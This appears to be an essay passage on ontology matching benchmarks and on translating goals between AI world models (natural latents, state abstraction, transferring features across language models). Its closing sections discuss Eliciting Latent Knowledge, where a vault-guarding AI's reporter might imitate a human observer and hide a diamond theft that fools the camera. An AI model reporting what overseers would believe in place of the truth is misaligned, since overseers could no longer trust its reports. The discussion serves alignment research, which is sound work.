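Even when a definition exists, someone has to find it. The method behind Beth's theorem needs bridging axioms, which matching systems usually lack, so they have to infer a candidate definition from names, structure and instances.

OAEI's Complex track tests them on definitions like the earlier one of an accepted paper:

AcceptedPaper ≡ Paper ⊓ ∃hasDecision.Acceptance.

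OAEI's *Complex track* (2026) lists 79 correspondences of this kind for three conference ontologies, and 15,627 for ontologies of abnormal traits in humans, other mammals and worms. The biomedical definitions can be long. For example, "decreased circulating cortisol level" is defined as a decreased amount that inheres in cortisol that is part of blood, with the modifier "abnormal".

For the Conference data, people compare the answers with the reference by hand. Matcha was the only participant there in 2025, and Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues report that none of its complex correspondences were correct. All of them joined terms with "and". Some joined a class directly to a property, which the track's output language doesn't allow, just as "a paper and has a decision" doesn't name a kind of thing.

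The organisers also used two automatic measures that give partial credit. *Graph edit distance* turns the returned definition and the correct one into graphs, with classes and properties as nodes and constructions such as "and" as edges. It then finds the cheapest way to change one graph into the other by adding, removing or replacing parts. The score is

1 − (cost of the changes) / (largest possible cost).

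Precision is the sum of these scores divided by the number of returned correspondences, and recall is the same sum divided by the number in the reference. *Tree edit distance* compares the definitions as trees, and an algorithm pairs each returned correspondence with a similar one in the reference. The table shows some of the 2025 F-measures. AROA is a system from 2020 that the organisers included for comparison.

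| Ontologies | System | Graph edit distance | Tree edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference and ekaw | Matcha | 0.591 | 0.000 |
| Hydro3 and SWO (surface water) | Matcha | 0.568 | 0.000 |
| Hydro3 and SWO (surface water) | CMatch | 0.208 | 0.325 |
| GeoLink (geoscience) | Matcha | 0.355 | 0.002 |
| GeoLink (geoscience) | CMatch | 0.276 | 0.104 |
| GeoLink (geoscience) | AROA | 0.482 | 0.388 |

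Matcha could score 0.591 on the graph measure and still fail the comparison by hand, because the graph measure also counts simple matches between single terms. OAEI (2025) suggests that these simple matches may explain Matcha's good scores, and Silva and colleagues confirm that it returned few complex correspondences. OAEI also notes that Matcha's answers were not in the expected format, which may have contributed to the zeros. Neither result measures how often Matcha finds a correct definition.

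Matcha's biomedical scores, which use only graph edit distance, look better, at 0.465 for humans, 0.529 for mammals and 0.554 for worms. Matcha scored highest on the worm ontology, but by a separate count of the classes in each answer, only 56 of its 962 answers there used exactly the right classes, and 390 used none of them.

A score of about 0.2 on this kind of measure can be almost meaningless. Silva, Faria and Pesquita (2025), in *CMOMgen*, asked the language model GPT-4o-mini to define human traits without help. It scored 0.207 by graph edit distance, but only 0.001 when they checked just the classes it used. To help it, they then had a program select suitable terms by comparing names and embeddings, and they added to the prompt definitions that experts had written for other traits in the same ontology.

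| Help given to the model | Humans | Mammals | Worms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.207 | 0.198 | 0.201 |
| Selected terms | 0.265 | 0.278 | 0.250 |
| Example definitions | 0.617 | 0.643 | 0.731 |
| Both | 0.633 | 0.664 | 0.687 |

The examples made most of the difference. They probably helped mainly with the form of the definitions, which is very regular in these ontologies. For worms, adding the selected terms to the examples lowered the graph score but raised the score for correct classes from 0.340 to 0.404. An agent facing a new ontology might have no expert definitions to copy.

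An expert also graded the system's definitions of 50 traits that had not yet been defined. The expert gave 46% of the definitions full marks for fidelity and another 24% the next highest mark. However, these were the 50 traits for which the system was most confident that it had selected the right terms.

In *Improving LLM-based Ontology Matching with fine-tuning on synthetic data*, Santos Sousa, Lima and Trojahn (2025) made the search easier by giving language models small pieces of each ontology, chosen by hand so that they contained every term needed. On the Conference data, the best model, Qwen3-14B, had an F-measure of 0.55 for simple correspondences and 0.24 for complex ones. On four other data sets, it scored between 0.07 and 0.28 for complex correspondences.

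They also trained a smaller model on artificial examples. To make each example, another language model filled in the blanks in a randomly generated alignment and then wrote two ontologies to fit it. The researchers expected this to be easier than finding an alignment between two given ontologies. Training raised the smaller model's score for simple correspondences on Conference from 0.14 to 0.33. But the trained model returned only one-to-one matches, so it scored 0 on complex correspondences.

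Definitions with several terms on both sides are harder still. According to *Towards Complex Ontology Alignment using Large Language Models* (2024), most systems in the 2021 Complex track found no such definitions. That study gave a language model a description of the ontology's *modules*, each a group of axioms about one central notion, such as a person's age record. Barua, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Complex Ontology Alignment using LLMs*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o on data about the historical slave trade. They checked 100 rules by hand. GPT-4o had identified every required term for 37 of them and at least half of the terms for 72.

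A system can find the right terms and still combine them incorrectly. Barua and colleagues did not score how GPT-4o combined terms, because they consider this step straightforward once the terms are known. In their own example, they give GPT-4o full marks for finding Person, hasAgeRecord and AgeRecord, but its final rule uses the broader class AgentRecord instead of AgeRecord. In CMOMgen, the definition of a cleft chin contained the right terms but had "cleft" and "chin" swapped.

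All these models are much weaker than the best ones available in late 2026, which may make fewer such mistakes. Some of the mistakes are hard for people to notice. In one CMOMgen definition, about an overgrowth of lung cells, GPT-4o-mini added a term labelled "lung", but the identifier, which is what a program would read, belongs to the pontine raphe nucleus, part of the brainstem.

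## Concepts that two models share only approximately

The definitions that Beth's theorem guarantees are exact, but most agents learn their models from noisy data and state them as probabilities. A concept from the old model may then match something in the new one usually but not always. The agent could still use the match if it knew how often the match fails and how much harm the failures cause.

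### The pointers problem

A *latent variable* is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly, such as the bias of a coin. John Wentworth points out in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that people mostly value latent variables of their own world models. People's eyes receive light, but they care about trees, cars and other people. They care about the actual values of these variables, not their own estimates of them. Someone may want a friend who went missing ten years ago to be happy, and never find out whether the friend is.

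Wentworth imagines an AI system that learns what people want by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. Some of these worlds include a genocide in a remote country. If none of the pictures of such a world show the genocide, people will rank that world as highly as a peaceful one. If a few pictures show mass graves on the news, people will rank that world low, and the system may conclude that they prefer genocides that stay out of the news.

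The system could instead ask people to rank its actions, but they may be unable to predict the results, or even to describe the actions in their own terms. For example, a premodern thinker's world model had no concept of genetic engineering. Watching people's behavior is not enough either, because the system cannot learn from their choices how much they value the happiness of strangers whom those choices never affect.

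The *pointers problem* is to find which variables in another world model, if any, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and to define what "correspond" means. Some latent variables have no counterpart. For example, if a person wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, it is unclear what would satisfy the wish. The problem resembles an ontological crisis split between two agents, because the goal is defined in the person's model but the predictions come from the system's. The system may predict badly if it uses the person's model, but the goal may be undefined in its own.

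Wentworth expects some concepts to have counterparts in other models. Trees follow a pattern that recurs in many places, so examining one tree gives information about others. An alien with a very different model could notice this too.

### Two conditions that guarantee a translation

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) makes this idea precise using two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same two observable variables, X₁ and X₂. The models give exactly the same probabilities for X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice and Bob could be a person and an AI system, or one agent before and after it changes its model.

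A latent variable Λ can meet two conditions. The first, *mediation*, is that Λ explains everything X₁ and X₂ have to do with each other. Once one knows Λ, learning X₁ gives no further information about X₂:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

The second, *redundancy*, is that one can work out Λ from either observable alone:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a *natural latent*. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two well-separated parts of the gas. Either X₁ or X₂ is enough to estimate the temperature very precisely, and given the temperature, each provides almost no information about the other.

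Their main theorem is that if one variable mediates between X₁ and X₂, and another is redundant across them, then the first determines the second. This is because all the information X₁ and X₂ share has to pass through the mediator, and they both contain the redundant variable, so the mediator must contain it too. If Alice's variable is a natural latent, then it is a function of any latent variable of Bob's that mediates between X₁ and X₂.

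Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse. Suppose Alice's variable mediates, and she wants a guarantee that it will be a function of any mediator Bob might use. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, because the two are independent given either one. Alice's variable must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

To translate a goal, each model has to meet only one of the two conditions. The old concept has to be redundant, and the new model's variables have to mediate. One can then compute the translation from the observables. For a given value of Bob's variable, his model predicts which values of X₁ are possible. Alice's function f₁ maps all of them to the same value, which is the translation.

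De Blanc's structural maps could not distinguish the two faces of the unseen coin. This method doesn't help with that coin, because no observation determines which face is up, so "heads" isn't redundant. But when a concept is redundant, the observations determine which value in one model corresponds to which value in the other.

### A coin flipped two thousand times

Concepts seldom meet the conditions exactly. Wentworth and Lorell therefore allow errors, which they measure in bits of entropy. The entropy H(Y | Z) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once one knows Z. It is 0 if Z determines Y, and 1 bit if Y is still like the toss of a fair coin. If the mediation condition fails by ε_med and each redundancy condition by at most ε_red, then the uncertainty about the redundant variable Λ′, given the mediator Λ, is at most

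H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

In the worked example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, takes the median result (in effect, whether heads or tails came up more often), and repeats this with another 1,000 flips. She initially considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. The mediator is the bias, and the two batches are independent given the bias, so ε_med is 0. The redundant variable is the majority in the first batch. The first batch determines it exactly, and the second batch leaves an average uncertainty about it of 0.058 bits. The bound is therefore about 0.12 bits.

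The actual uncertainty is smaller. By direct calculation, someone who knows the bias has about 0.04 bits of uncertainty about the majority and would guess it wrong about 1.3% of the time. So if Alice thinks of coins as "heads coins" and "tails coins", and Bob thinks of them as having a numerical bias, her concept translates well into his model.

But this figure is an average over all coins. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from coins with a bias close to one half, and for an exactly fair coin, knowing the bias doesn't help. An agent whose goal depended on the majority would have a translation that was reliable for most coins but useless for a few.

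### When the two models predict differently

The theorem requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. An agent usually adopts a new model because it predicts better, so the requirement often fails for the observations that prompted the change. In the case of Newtonian mass, the old and new theories make nearly the same predictions about slow bodies but not about fast ones. Wentworth and Lorell claim only that concepts carry over where the old theory predicted correctly.

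Two models can make nearly equal predictions and still have very different natural latents, as Wentworth and Lorell showed in an earlier post, *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*. In their example, a cable carries a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the output is a copy of the input, and Bob is almost certain that it is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's theory a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰. By the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which de Blanc also used, their predictions are only about 50 bits apart. But Alice's natural latent is the entire million-bit message, and Bob's is empty. Both variables meet the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit.

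Several commenters doubted that this was a defect. One pointed out that a short but decisive experiment can rightly change how researchers divide up a system, and another that Alice and Bob believe they live in very different worlds. In this example, a single message through the cable would settle the dispute. Two agents that keep testing their predictions on the same things would not keep such different beliefs, but an agent about to do something neither model has been tested on could be in Bob's position.

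Wentworth and Lorell found a partial fix, which uses a particular natural latent built by redrawing each observable at random, given the others. In the cable example, Alice's and Bob's versions of this latent still differ by about a million bits, but what each value implies about the message differs by only about 100 bits on average. They later proved a bound of this kind for any two sets of predictions. The bound weakens as the number of observables grows, and they call it mediocre.

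### How much noise costs

Two posts from the summer of 2026 connect natural latents to older results in information theory. *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) compares three measures of what two variables have in common. The Gács–Körner common information is the most information that two people, each seeing only one of the variables, could work out and be certain to agree on. Mutual information is the number of bits that one variable gives about the other. The Wyner common information is the size of the simplest variable that fully explains the connection between the two. The Gács–Körner common information is never larger than the mutual information, which is never larger than the Wyner common information. An exact natural latent exists only if all three are equal.

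Even slight noise makes them unequal. Suppose X₁ is a fair bit and X₂ is a copy of it, except that with some probability a fresh random bit replaces the copy:

| Probability of replacement | Bits both can extract with certainty | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.955 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.714 |

With 1% noise, the two variables still share almost all their statistical information, but no exact natural latent connects them. So in practice, the approximate version of the theorem is the one that matters.

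The sequel, *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026), works out how small the errors can be. Suppose Alice and Bob watch the same room through different cameras. For any concept Λ, let Bob's *remainder* be what his camera would add to Alice's knowledge of Λ, and define hers likewise. The two remainders always add up to

I(Λ; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁; X₂) + I(X₁; X₂ | Λ),

where I is mutual information. The first two terms are the information that the concept carries beyond what the cameras share, and the last is the shared information that the concept leaves unexplained.

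For normally distributed observations with correlation ρ, a concept that explains the whole connection has an average remainder of at least ½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits. This is about 0.46 bits for ρ = 0.9 and approaches half a bit as the two views become nearly identical, but drops to zero when they are exactly identical. If Alice and Bob leave some of the connection unexplained, they can reduce the larger of the two errors to about a fifth of a bit when their views overlap closely, but not to zero.

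Half a bit is much more than the 0.058 bits in Carol's example, but the two figures measure different things. If Alice has 1,000 flips, she knows the bias of a roughly fair coin to within about 0.016. Bob's 1,000 flips would reduce that to 0.011. This halves the variance, which always yields half a bit, however much data she already has. The remainder therefore concerns the last digit of the estimate. It would rarely matter to an agent that wants roughly fair coins, though it could matter to one that has to find the fairest coin in the world.

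These posts use a weaker version of redundancy, in which a second view adds little information about the concept but the first need not determine it. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a variable approximately meets the weaker version, another variable meets the stronger version about as closely. Their first proof, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, contained an invalid step, and they published a new proof in August 2026. The weaker version is easier to test for in data, since one can look for three variables that each mediate between the other two.

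### Which valued concepts meet the conditions

A concept isn't redundant if no observation, or only one, reveals it. The missing friend's happiness fails because the agent observes nothing that depends on it. Wentworth's earlier post also mentions a smiling face that may be a rictus grin. A photograph doesn't distinguish a sincere smile from such a grin, so sincerity isn't redundant across photographs. It may come closer to being redundant across a longer record of what the person says and does, so whether a concept qualifies depends on which observations one chooses.

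*A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes Wentworth and Lorell for repeatedly using gases, dogs, trees and biased coins as examples and very rarely discussing friendship, loyalty, beauty or goodness. Yet these vaguer concepts come up most in discussions of human values. The post proposes test cases ranging from balls and oranges to monogamy and consciousness.

Commenters added harder examples, including honesty. One asked whether it is dishonest to set a trap that makes ants carry poison home as food. Most people would say no, apparently because they don't regard ants as partners in communication. The commenter worries that a far more capable AI system might regard people the same way. If so, the system could predict everything people call honest among themselves without having any reason to apply the concept to how it treats them. Natural latents can't settle this, because the theorem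 concerns what a concept contains, not when an agent should apply it.

Another commenter doubted that "chair" is a natural concept, because rocking chairs, stools and airplane seats have little in common except that one person can sit on them. An agent that watched people use furniture could probably infer the concept, but one that saw only shapes and materials might not.

Real concepts also come in layers, whereas the theorem deals with one variable at a time. Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* allows for layers by attaching a separate latent variable to each set of observations. *A Summary of Condensation and its Relation to Natural Latents* (2026) illustrates this with 36 points that fall into four clusters, which form two larger groups. One variable gives the centre of each cluster, another the centre of each group, and a third the shape that all the clusters share. The theory scores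 a model by how little information it takes to describe any chosen set of points. If two models have perfect scores, each concept in one is a function of its counterpart in the other and the more general concepts above that counterpart. Agreement between natural latents is the special case with a single layer.

Condensation keeps the main assumption that the two agents already share a few variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments. *Condensation & Relevance* notes that both theories start from these variables and derive the shared concepts from them.

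### What an approximate translation costs

An agent that adopts a more detailed model could keep making decisions with its old, coarser one. *State abstraction* merges detailed states into groups and treats each group as a single state. The heating agent might merge "mild air between cold walls" with "mild air between mild walls". It would then take the same action in both, although a room with cold walls cools faster and may need the heater sooner.

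Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, prove how much an agent can lose this way. The agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at every step, and a reward t steps in the future counts γᵗ times as much as one now, where γ is below 1. The total can therefore never exceed 1/(1 − γ). The *optimal Q-value* of an action in a state is the expected total if the agent takes that action and then acts as well as possible. Suppose that for any two merged states, the optimal Q-values of each action differ by at most ε. If the agent follows the best plan for the merged model, its loss compared with the best detailed plan is at most

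2ε / (1 − γ)².

In the proof, merging introduces an error of up to ε at each time step, and these errors add up to at most ε/(1 − γ) in the merged model's Q-values. The agent may overrate a bad action by that much and underrate the best one by the same amount, so the action it chooses can be worse than the best one by up to 2ε/(1 − γ). It can make such a mistake at every time step, which multiplies the bound by another 1/(1 − γ).

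For ε = 0.01, the bound depends heavily on how much the agent cares about the future:

| γ | Largest possible total reward | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 200 |

In the last row, the agent can't lose 200, because it could never have more than 100. The bound therefore guarantees nothing, as Abel and colleagues note for any bound that reaches the largest possible total. With γ = 0.99, ε would have to be below 0.005 to give any guarantee. The agent won't necessarily do badly, since the bound covers the worst case.

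An agent also has to solve the detailed problem to know the optimal Q-values, and states are often merged to avoid solving it. Abel and colleagues therefore prove a second bound for merging states with similar rewards and transitions, which are easier to check. This bound is much looser and grows with the number of states. With 101 states, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, it allows a loss of up to 1,820, although the largest possible total reward is 10.

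Both bounds take the rewards of the detailed states as given. In an ontological crisis, those are what the agent lacks. A simpler calculation fits that case better. Suppose the agent plans with the full new model, and its translated utility for every state is within ε of what its designers intended. The value of any plan is then off by at most ε/(1 − γ), so by choosing the plan that looks best, the agent loses at most

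2ε / (1 − γ).

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this is 2 out of a possible 100. A goal can therefore survive translation errors quite well, even for an agent that plans far ahead, if the errors are small in *every* state.

The guarantees for natural latents limit only the average error under the predictions that the two models share. A planning agent looks for the states with the highest translated utility, so it tends to choose those that the translation overrates. If a single state has a translated utility of 1 but an intended utility of 0, and the agent can reach it quickly and stay there, it may lose almost the whole 100. The average error could still be tiny if that state was very unlikely before the agent started planning. Someone who wanted to use both results would have to bound the error in the states that the agent could bring about, including ones that neither model has much data on.

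### Finding one network's concepts in another

Wentworth and Lorell expect different minds to share many concepts in practice. They point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, so babies must already have a short list of possible meanings. They also cite engineers' success in merging separate neural networks. Experiments with language models test the idea more directly, since researchers can look for a particular concept in two networks.

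*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) describes an experiment with pairs of smaller and larger language models. A language model processes text by passing a long list of numbers, called activations, from layer to layer. The researchers ran both models on the same text and fitted an *affine map* to predict one model's activations from the other's. An affine map multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a constant. The shared text corresponds to the observations on which Alice and Bob agree.

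They then used the map to transfer *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder describes activations as combinations of a few *features* from a large dictionary, and many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts. Starting from the smaller model's dictionary reduced the compute needed to train one for the larger model by up to 50%. The map also transferred probes, which detect a concept, and steering vectors, which make a model express one. But some kinds of feature transferred noticeably better than others, so success with one concept doesn't show that another will transfer.

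The strongest contrary result comes from a single network. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same activations of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random initialization. When each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, only about 30% of them were shared between autoencoders.

The two results are compatible because the affine map translates the whole space of activations, whereas a dictionary divides that space into separate concepts, and there seem to be many workable ways to divide it. If designers attach an agent's goal to a direction in the space, a map can carry that direction to a new network. But if they attach the goal to a dictionary entry because the entry looks like "diamond", another dictionary for the same network may have no such entry, or may split the concept among several entries.

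Even strong agreement between today's networks may come from the human origin of their data. *An Ontology of Representations* argues that AI systems are converging on the statistics of the world at a human scale, filtered through people's instruments and theories, and not on an objective list of what the world contains. If so, two language models trained on similar text would share the concept "diamond" partly because people wrote about diamonds. A system trained mainly on particle-detector data would be a better test of whether the concept survives a change of ontology, because that data would not already be divided into human concepts.

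## Who decides that a translation is correct

To find out whether a new system still has the concept "diamond", researchers have to know which of its internal concepts would count as the right one. Every F-measure in ontology matching depends on a similar judgement, often made by only a few people.

### How people make reference alignments

The yearly campaign's reference alignments come from several sources. People curated the Anatomy reference by hand. The Bio-ML organisers extract theirs from Mondo and UMLS, two medical resources that already link terms from different vocabularies. For the encyclopedia-like databases, Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues report that experts matched the classes and properties, while the matches between individual entries come from links that editors had put on the wiki pages.

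Cheatham and Hitzler, in *Conference v2.0*, describe how the Conference reference came about. In 2006 and 2007 there was none, and experts labelled the systems' matches as correct, incorrect or unclear, then discussed the unclear ones at "consensus workshops". In 2008 the organisers compiled a reference for five ontologies from the majority opinion of three people. By 2009 they had extended it to seven and dropped the workshops, and they later dropped the label "unclear". Every correspondence in the reference has a confidence of 1, so a system's developer can't see which ones people found doubtful.

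Cheatham and Hitzler wanted to know whether other experts would agree with the three. They first asked experts to judge 757 matches. The experts refused, so Cheatham and Hitzler cut the list to the 168 matches in the reference that at least one of 15 good matching systems had missed. Thirteen experts then answered yes or no to whether the two terms in each match mean the same thing.

A majority of the 13 experts accepted 106 of the 168 correspondences. The experts were unanimous on only nine and split seven to six on 40, and the average split was roughly nine to four. For example, 69% accepted matching "social event" with "social program", but only 38% accepted matching "attendee" with "delegate". The other 141 correspondences in the reference join identical names, and Cheatham and Hitzler assumed that the experts would have accepted them all. On that assumption, the majority's recall against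 the official reference is (106 + 141) / 309, or 0.80. Individual experts had F-measures between 0.78 and 0.95, and the best system of 2013 had 0.74. The official reference reflects the opinions of three particular people, which a system would have to reproduce to get a perfect score.

The disagreement doesn't seem to come from carelessness. Cheatham and Hitzler put the same 168 questions to 40 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The share of workers who accepted a correspondence was usually close to the share of experts who did. The ten workers who did best on the obvious questions gave no better results than ten picked at random.

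Cheatham and Hitzler suggest that people disagree about which matches are correct partly because alignments serve different purposes. An agent ordering lunch for every attendee could reasonably treat "attendee" and "delegate" as equivalent. If its goal were to give every delegate a vote, the same translation could let attendees who aren't delegates vote.

### Scores under a majority standard

Cheatham and Hitzler published a version of the reference that lists the share of experts who accept each correspondence. The campaign still uses an uncertain reference of this kind. The simpler of two scoring methods counts a correspondence as correct if at least half of the experts accept it. The table shows some 2025 results.

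| System | Precision, official | Recall, official | F-measure, official | Precision, majority | Recall, majority | F-measure, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIN | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| LogMap | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Matcha | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| LSMatch | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.66 |

ALIN's recall rises from 0.70 to 0.81 under the majority standard, although its answers are the same. This standard removes the correspondences that most people reject and adds none. ALIN had missed most of the removed correspondences, so removing them raises its recall. The few it had found now count as errors, so its precision falls. Matcha's precision changes much more, probably because its confidences vary and the organisers can choose a different threshold under each standard. Across all seven systems, the gap between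 the best and worst F-measure shrinks from 0.11 to 0.04.

Under a majority standard, a vote of seven to six still settles whether a correspondence is correct. The second method instead uses the share of people who accept the correspondence. If that share is b and a system gives the correspondence confidence s, the system's count of correct answers rises by b × s. Any excess of s over b counts as a false match, and any shortfall counts as a missed one. For example, 69% of people accepted the match between "social event" and "social program", so a system that is certain of it gets 0.69 of a correct answer and 0.31 of a false match.

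An agent shouldn't read these shares as probabilities, though. The 38% for "attendee" and "delegate" may mean that the translation is acceptable for some purposes but not others. In that case, the agent needs to know the purpose of its goal, and a more precise percentage wouldn't help.

### When the person makes mistakes

In the Interactive track, a matching system can ask a user about doubtful pairs while it works. A program simulates the user by looking up each answer in the reference alignment. Since 2015, according to the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative's *OAEI-2022 Campaign*, the track has also simulated users who make mistakes, by giving the wrong answer with a set probability. The table shows the F-measures from 2025, averaged over ten runs.

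| Data and system | No help | No errors | 10% errors | 20% errors | 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference, ALIN | 0.665 | 0.790 | 0.708 | 0.635 | 0.574 |
| Conference, LogMap | 0.686 | 0.723 | 0.700 | 0.683 | 0.680 |
| Anatomy, ALIN | 0.913 | 0.932 | 0.909 | 0.887 | 0.865 |
| Anatomy, LogMap | 0.880 | 0.912 | 0.893 | 0.881 | 0.873 |

On Conference, perfect answers help ALIN a great deal, but with 20% errors it would do better not to ask. The reason is that few of the pairs it asks about are true. Let p be the share of true pairs and e the error rate. A "yes" is correct if the pair is true and the person is right, and incorrect if the pair is false and the person is wrong, so the share of "yes" answers that are correct is

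p(1 − e) / (p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e).

This is below one half whenever p is smaller than e. The published figures imply that about one in eight of ALIN's pairs was true. With a person who made no errors, ALIN asked about 554 pairs, of which about 69 would be true and 485 false. A person with a 30% error rate would accept 48 of the true pairs and 146 of the false ones, so only a quarter of the "yes" answers would be correct. The measured share was 23.6%. The "no" answers were much more reliable, with 95% correct.

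LogMap queried 246 pairs, about a fifth of which were true, and it uses the answers only to filter its existing candidates. ALIN can also add new candidates during the process, which probably helps explain why mistakes harm ALIN more.

The organisers also score each system against the person's answers, including the wrong ones. By this standard, ALIN's F-measure on Conference rises from 0.790 with no errors to 0.842 at a 30% error rate, while its score against the true reference falls to 0.574. A developer who had only the person's answers would think ALIN was improving.

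An agent could ask several people and accept a translation only if they all agreed. If one pair in eight is true and each person errs 30% of the time, a unanimous "yes" from three people would be correct about 64% of the time, but the agent would reject about two thirds of the true pairs. These figures assume that people's mistakes are independent, but a name that misleads one person may well mislead the next.

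### Language models and crowds as judges

A language model could replace the person. In *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment*, a model checks LogMap's doubtful pairs. A program turns each pair into a question that the model must answer with true or false, such as whether "alveolus epithelium", which belongs to "lung epithelium", means the same thing as "Alveolar_Epithelium", which belongs to "Epithelium". The question also includes the terms' synonyms.

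The researchers tried five models with six kinds of prompt on nine tasks. On average, the best combination, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash, accepted 82% of the correct pairs and rejected 73% of the wrong ones. The results varied a lot, and on one task it accepted only 48% of the correct pairs. With its help, LogMap's average F-measure rose from 0.737 to 0.749. On most tasks this was about as good as the help of a simulated person with 20% errors. (The experiment included no real experts for comparison.)

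About half of LogMap's doubtful pairs were true, so by these averages about 76% of the model's "yes" answers would be correct. If only one pair in eight were true, as with ALIN, about 30% of the same model's "yes" answers would be correct. An agent that generated many candidate translations and asked a language model about each would be closer to the ALIN case, so it should narrow the list before asking.

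The researchers also checked whether the model had memorised the answers. On one task, they gave it only the terms' identifiers, without names or context, and it did hardly better than chance. The model therefore probably hadn't memorised the published list of identifier pairs, but its training data could still have included the same pairs by name.

Qiang, Wang and Taylor (2027), in *Crowd-OM*, propose to collect votes from many people online. Their system asks about *disputed* pairs, which appear in either the reference alignment or a matching system's answer but not in both. It also mixes in test questions with known answers, and a person's trust, τ, is the share of these that he or she gets right. The score of a pair is

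w = (1/N) × (the sum of τ over everyone who votes yes),

where N is the number of voters, and the pair passes if w is above 0.5. This formula discounts a novice's "yes" but not a novice's "no", because every "no" simply adds 0. If 80 of 100 people vote yes and each has a trust of 0.6, the score is only 0.48 and the pair fails. Such caution may be useful when true pairs are rare, but it isn't the same as giving experts more influence.

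Crowd-OM also fills in answers that follow from earlier ones. If a person has matched A with B, the system can mark every other candidate for B as wrong. Like stable matching, this assumes that each term has only one partner. People can change their votes at any time, because Qiang and colleagues think matching typically has no persistent ground truth. Their example is "NCI", which usually means the National Cancer Institute but is more likely to mean the National Computational Infrastructure in Australian research.

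So far, Qiang and colleagues have tested Crowd-OM only with simulated voters, 100 at a time, on 45 data sets. Weighting votes by trust helped when 10% to 60% of the voters were experts. The simulation treats the existing reference as complete and correct, although one proposed use of Crowd-OM is to update such references. The test answers counted as correct also come from pairs on which the reference and the matching system agree, so a voter who rightly disagrees with both would lose influence.

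### Training a translator on human labels

People could label some examples and train a program to translate the rest, instead of being asked about each translation. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain how this can fail even if every label is correct. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor uses the camera's footage so far and a proposed plan to predict what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted footage, and the system carries out the plans whose footage they are likely to rate highest.

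Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief replace the diamond with a convincing fake. People watching the footage would still see a diamond, but the predictor must represent the theft in some form to predict the footage correctly. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a *reporter*, a program that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer.

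At least two kinds of reporter would fit these labels. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into the person's. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, for example, the translator finds the diamond and checks whether its position is inside the vault. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the footage. In the simple cases people are right, so the two give the same answers. When a fake fools the camera, only the direct translator reports that the diamond is not in the vault. If people mislabel some of the training cases, the human simulator fits the labels better, much as ALIN scored higher against a person who made more mistakes.

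Christiano and colleagues look for training data that would distinguish a reporter that translates the model's internal state from one that simulates a human observer. One person could tamper with the camera and then label the footage, so that the label reflects more than an observer could see. But a reporter could still match these labels by simulating a very careful observer who checks for every trick people know. AI assistants could teach people new tricks, but training a network may discover patterns faster than any process people can follow.

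As a last resort, people could adopt whatever model best predicts the footage and use it to produce the labels. But that model may not contain the concept "diamond", in which case the judges would face their own ontological crisis and could label only the footage itself.

Christiano and colleagues admit that they can't specify exactly what a direct translator should compute, or even say why one should exist. They avoid part of this difficulty by considering only clear cases, such as a thief quickly swapping a diamond for a fake. They set aside a swap that replaces the diamond's atoms one at a time over many years.

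In 2021 they hoped for significant progress within a year. The 2026 impossibility theorem by Friedl, Ward and colleagues supports their worry. But it doesn't show that training will usually produce a human simulator, and it leaves open methods that use more than feedback on behaviour.

### Extending a concept from easy cases

Alex Flint's *implications of automated ontology identification* asks what would follow if someone did find a reliable method for training reporters. The argument has four premises:

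1. The question has a true yes-or-no answer in every case under consideration.
2. The reporter never answers yes when the truth is no, although it may wrongly answer no.
3. From correct labels for a set of easy cases, the method finds a reporter that also answers yes in at least one case outside that set.
4. However large the set of easy cases becomes, people can train a new predictor that computes what the next reporter needs.

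By the second premise, any new "yes" must be correct, so people can add it to the labels and train again. By the third and fourth, they can repeat this until they have covered every case. A few labels about ordinary diamonds would then determine whether the diamond is in the vault for every arrangement of matter, however strange.

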